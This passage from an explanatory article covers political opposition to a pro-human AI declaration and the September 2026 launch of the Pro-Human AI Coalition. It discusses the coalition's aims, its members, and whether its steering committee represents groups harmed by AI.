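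Opposition came mainly from outside the coalition. Minsky had said he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from left or right. But AFP, in a report carried by TAG24, noted fierce criticism of the institute from the White House and Silicon Valley, where people accused it of "doomerism" that would help China. David Sacks, who helped lead the writing of the White House's AI policy, also attacked Humans First, another group that unites left and right. He called it "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Bannon's support had not protected the wider movement from attacks by Trump's officials.

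### From a declaration to a permanent coalition

On 15 September 2026 more than 50 organisations formed a lasting alliance with a similar name, announced in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The businessman Frank McCourt founded Project Liberty, which works to give people control over their own data. He and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute are among the coalition's co-founders.

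The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate state, federal and international policy, design alternative AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, and create demand for better products. It will also develop messages shown to move people "from concern to action", a gap that most of the polls left unexplained. Its members include AI Safety Asia, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank.

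Those aims are broad enough for both AI communities, but a narrower group sets the priorities. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. None of them is a union, a church or a civil-rights organisation. The teachers' union helped write the declaration, but the committee could decide the coalition's strategy without consulting any group of people AI has harmed.

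The coalition was three weeks old in early October, too new for anyone to judge its results or for its partners to have many complaints. Its first hard decision will probably come when a legislature offers it part of what it wants. If it accepted a bill with tests for loss of control but no protection against discrimination, civil-rights groups would learn how seriously the coalition took the word "fair". It could reassure these groups now by giving one of them a seat on the steering committee and publishing the terms on which it would reject such a bill.
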